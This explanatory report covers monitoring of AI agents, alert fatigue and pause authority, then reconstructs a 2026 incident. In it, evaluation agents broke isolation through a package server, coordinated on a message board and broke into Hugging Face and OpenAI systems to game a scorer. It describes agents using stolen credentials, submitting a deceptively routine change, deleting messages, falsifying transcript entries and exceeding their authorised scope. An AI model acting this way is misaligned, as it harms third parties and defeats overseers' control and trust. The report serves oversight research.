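People read alerts less carefully after seeing many false alarms. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each alert gets through 48 in an eight-hour day. If 0.9% of alerts are real, the reviewer will see about one real case every 2.3 days, and could dismiss every alert unread and be right more than 99% of the time. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff of security operations centres, who face thousands of alerts a day and often miss the important ones. They add that people reviewing agents need to know the field as well as how to sort alerts, for example to tell a defensible decision about a bank customer from a discriminatory one.

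There seem to be no studies yet of fatigue among people who review agents' runs, so the comparison with security staff is the best available evidence. An operator can measure the problem by occasionally adding a known harmful run to the queue and recording whether the reviewer recognises it. If reviewers miss these runs, the operator should raise the alert threshold or add another layer of automatic review before hiring more people to read the same queue.

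Someone also has to be available to receive alerts. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that, outside the training of its most advanced models, OpenAI's alerts reach people only during working hours, and that OpenAI has turned them off for internal Codex traffic. Anthropic mostly reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, and for some traffic it reads only a 0.2% sample. If a monitor raises an alert at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent can keep running for 63 hours. An operator without staff on call can let the monitor pause high-risk runs automatically until someone is available to decide whether to resume them.

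Many people should be able to pause a run, because a mistaken pause usually does little harm. Choosing who can resume it takes more care. In OpenAI's whole-run system, the user decides whether to resume, which works well when the user knows the task and would bear the consequences of a mistake. But the user also wants the task finished. If the alert concerns other people's data or another company's systems, someone without a stake in the result should decide, such as a member of the security team. Stopping a training run affects far more people than stopping one session. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes trends in the monitors' flags as one input to decisions to continue, change or pause training.

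Whoever has the authority to stop a run also needs a safe way to do it. An agent halfway through moving a customer database may do more damage if it stops immediately than if it finishes the current batch. The operator should therefore decide before the run where the agent can stop safely, and give the reviewer a way to revoke the agent's credentials immediately if waiting for that point would do more harm.

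## Reconstructing an incident from logs: two investigations in 2026

When nobody stops agents in time, investigators have to work out what they did from the records. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal server meant only for installing software packages. About 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

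Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks they could not solve. According to the company's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and tasks from this group made up 93% of those the agents discussed in their messages. The agents looked for other ways to get a passing score and came to think that Hugging Face might hold answers or details of the scoring.

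### From the first message to the decisive alert

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note on the package server, asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI reports no response |
| Late May | Agents used the server to reach the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and the internet |
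| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation and the message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made the server unavailable | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which cleared the message board, and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
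| 8 July | Agents started a new message board | OpenAI reports no response |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later |

The decisive alert came 68 days after the first message. By then, people at OpenAI had seen part of the problem at least three times, and those who responded on 27 June had connected the network activity to the message board. But OpenAI's technical report says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. Better logging would not have solved this communication problem, because the earlier responders already had the relevant facts.

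The alert of 19 July did not concern Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection a day later, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. Neither company could have identified the whole incident from its records alone.

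### Why no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the monitors missing from these evaluations already covered many of the company's training runs and most of its internal coding agents. The technical report explains that OpenAI had concentrated this monitoring on internal coding rather than research.

OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. That is a good reason to disable a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but not to leave out a monitor that only reads the log and alerts staff, since such a monitor would not change the agents' scores.

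In a retrospective test, OpenAI found that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The previous section's caution about replays also applies here, because OpenAI had already learned from the incident.

Paging staff earlier would also have helped only if they had acted, and the staff who responded on 27 June let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts, and responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This change addresses the June failure more directly than a better monitor would.

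### How the outside investigators worked

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk and two colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had seven questions to answer, including what the agents did, why they did it, how they worked together and whether they tried to hide it.

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and soon received some 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set was skewed towards runs that fitted what the company already knew. For the third visit, OpenAI instead supplied every transcript from the evaluation between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the message board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. All contained the agents' full reasoning,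 and many were millions of tokens long.

The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments, because agents could post only short texts and had to split files into pieces. A program grouped the fragments by their labels and numbering, then tried to decode each group. This left about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages.

Agents signed their messages with names they had made up, and any agent could use another's name. One agent admitted doing so by accident. To identify which agent wrote each message, the investigators searched the transcripts for the action that wrote it. They found that a name usually did refer to one agent. They also found that a recurring word in the messages, which they had first taken for a phase of a project, was an agent's name.

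**Estimating the times.** The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for single actions. Sometimes, however, a tool's output included the current time. If entries $a$ and $b$ have known times $t_a$ and $t_b$, the estimate for an entry $k$ between them is

$$\hat{t}_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a).$$

For example, if entry 200 happened at 10:00 and entry 260 at 10:30, the estimate for entry 220 is 10:10. The formula assumes every step took equally long. If one of the steps between entries 200 and 220 was a 20-minute download, the true time would be about 10:23.

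To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test gives little evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any. As a further check, OpenAI supplied the exact times of 20 actions. Ten of these fell between known times, and their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

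Such estimates can show how the agents' work changed over several hours, but they can't reliably show which of two agents acted first if their actions were minutes apart. In one case, three agents appeared to have developed a technique before the agent whose version became popular, but the investigators could not rule out that the times were wrong.

**Inferring roles and projects.** GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections. For each section, it listed the most important messages the agent had written or acted on and summarized the context. A second model then sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work, which the investigators merged into broader projects. They combined two projects because the model could not reliably tell them apart.

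The resulting collection held about 110,000 messages, far more than agents had posted, partly because it included failed attempts to post. Its figures for how the agents divided their effort are therefore more useful than its totals. One agent took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those sent while it was active. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 49%.

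The reconstruction also shows that the agents changed course quickly. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined the attack.

### Estimating how much of the record was missing

To find out how much they were missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board during their second visit. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages concerning Hugging Face and traced 25%. After allowing for missed matches, it put the coverage at roughly 30%. If only one agent had done something, the investigators would probably not have had its transcript. The low coverage led OpenAI to supply the larger set.

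With the larger set of transcripts, the investigators drew another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them. For six more, they identified the agent and had a transcript from it, but found no record of the message being written. They could not explain the remaining message. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts included only a bit over 90% of it.

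A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about both figures. The usual margin of error, $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, works badly close to 100%. For 99 matches it gives a range of 97% to 101%, which is impossible. A more exact method finds the lowest true share $p$ at which a result this good would still have a 2.5% chance. The chance of at least 99 matches in 100 is

$$p^{100} + 100\,p^{99}(1-p),$$

which equals 2.5% when $p$ is about 94.6%. Applying the same method to both figures gives:

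| Share of messages | Matches in 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The author's transcript is in the set | 99 | 94.6% to nearly 100% |
| The action that wrote the message is in the set | 93 | 86% to 97% |

The sample therefore supports the first conclusion slightly less strongly than "well over 95%" suggests. If the true share were 97%, about one sample in five would contain no more than one failure. The second figure is less certain, and estimating it to within about two percentage points would take around 625 messages. However, a separate estimate supports it. Resets of the agents' working environments had erased about 3% to 4% of their activity from the transcripts, and some transcripts ended too early.

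A reset also removed the most recent part of an agent's own memory but left its messages on the board. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that later found them there and could not remember sending them. The board served as an outside record of messages that were missing from the transcript.

Sampling from the board can't show what agents communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package server, and the investigators judged that other channels carried a small minority. Agents also tried to delete messages. The investigators found no successful attempt, but OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained much wider access to its systems.

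The remaining gaps hardly affect the finding that hundreds of agents joined the attack, but they matter more for claims that something never happened. Agents made false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These all appeared to be small tests, though subtler false entries could have gone unnoticed.

### Errors by the AI analysts

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so Wijk and colleagues used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could, but acknowledge that they often had to accept the agents' judgement.

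Some of the errors they caught were serious. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look routine. The first analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. This bias is harder to correct than a random mistake, because a second opinion from the same model may repeat it.

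Small changes in the instructions could also change the results. One classifier found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in altering their own transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50%. Such a percentage depends on the definition used, so an operator should publish the definition with it.

The time estimates are the best-supported part of the AI-assisted work because the investigators could compare them with known answers. They had no known answers for the agents' motives, and did not have time to inspect the motive classifications in detail. In a similar investigation, people could label a random sample of transcripts before seeing the analysts' answers. The sample should include transcripts that the analysts did not flag, as OpenAI's checks on its own monitors do.

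### Objections to the investigation

Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. OpenAI chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's systems. The investigators were also not asked to determine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI had responded. One critic argued that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly if they could not study how the agents began to cooperate.

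The investigators answer that they stated these limits and drew no conclusions beyond them. OpenAI also brought them back twice to fill gaps they had identified. This is a fair defence of what they published, but it leaves the critic's question open. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. OpenAI's explanation is that the main model was trained while agents had access to the earlier message board, and that serious forms of unauthorised communication increased during one of the model's training runs. No outside investigator has confirmed this.

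Other critics denied that the investigation was independent, because OpenAI controlled the access, commented on drafts and could remove confidential information. Some wanted outside investigators to have the same powers as air-accident investigators. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the computing credits, and declare that the report discloses any removals by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

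That admission is a reason to be cautious about the report's tone and emphasis. It casts less doubt on the counts, though an outsider would need the transcripts to check them.

Critics also objected to using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst because it had taken part in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it lied, but concede that they might not have noticed. They argue that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. That justifies using AI analysts, but not relying on a single model. A second model from another developer could have repeated the most important searches, and people could then have investigated where the two disagreed.

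### The wiki case

In a case disclosed in September 2026, outsiders rebuilt a wiki's deleted pages from its public edit history, without internal logs or the company's cooperation.

An edit history normally stores each version of a page, the time of the change, and the account or network address it came from. In some ways this is better evidence than OpenAI's transcripts, because the times are exact rather than estimated and anyone can repeat the reconstruction while the history remains public. Deleting text from a page adds an entry to the history, and the earlier version stays unless an administrator removes it.

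Identifying who made the edits is harder. To confirm that a name belonged to a single agent, the investigators at OpenAI had to find that agent's actions in the transcripts. An edit history alone may not show whether several agents shared one account or one agent used several. A person could also have made some of the edits.

Outsiders also can't measure coverage the way the METR and Redwood team did. They can count the edits, but they have no second record of what else the agents did. The edit history can prove that someone posted a particular text at a particular time, but it can't rule out that the same agent acted elsewhere, or show which pages it read without changing them.

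### What the records could establish about intention

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it left open about intention |
|---|---|---|
| Security logs of OpenAI and Hugging Face | Which systems the agents entered, when, and with which credentials | Why they did it |
| Messages on the board | What agents asked of each other and offered to share | Whether a message stated its author's real reasons |
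| Transcripts with reasoning | What an agent wrote about its aims and limits before it acted | Whether the written reasons were the actual causes |
| Public edit history | What an account posted, changed or deleted | The author's private reasons, and often the author's identity |

Most of the agents already had the correct answers to their tasks, according to OpenAI, yet they continued the attack for days. The reasoning in the transcripts shows that they continued because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer and to reject one obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version had no such check. An observer had to know about this false belief to infer the agents' goal correctly. Someone who saw only their actions might conclude that they wanted something other than a passing score.

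The transcripts also show that some agents understood they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Incriminating statements like this are strong evidence of what the agents recognised. Some agents refused to take part because the work went beyond their task, but such concerns rarely stopped the others.

Their motives for joining are less certain. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The categories overlap, and nobody checked these classifications in detail. The agents' actions do support the motive of helping others, since some ran experiments that risked their own tasks to get information for the rest.

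Agents often discussed how to deceive the automated scorer or get past security checks, but the searches found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. In three to six cases, an agent considered alerting a person to what was happening, but none did. Both findings depend on analysts that sometimes missed deception.

No log could show whether the agents would have deceived people if they had expected people to read their transcripts. To find out, an investigator would have to test the same model in that situation. The METR and Redwood team could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.
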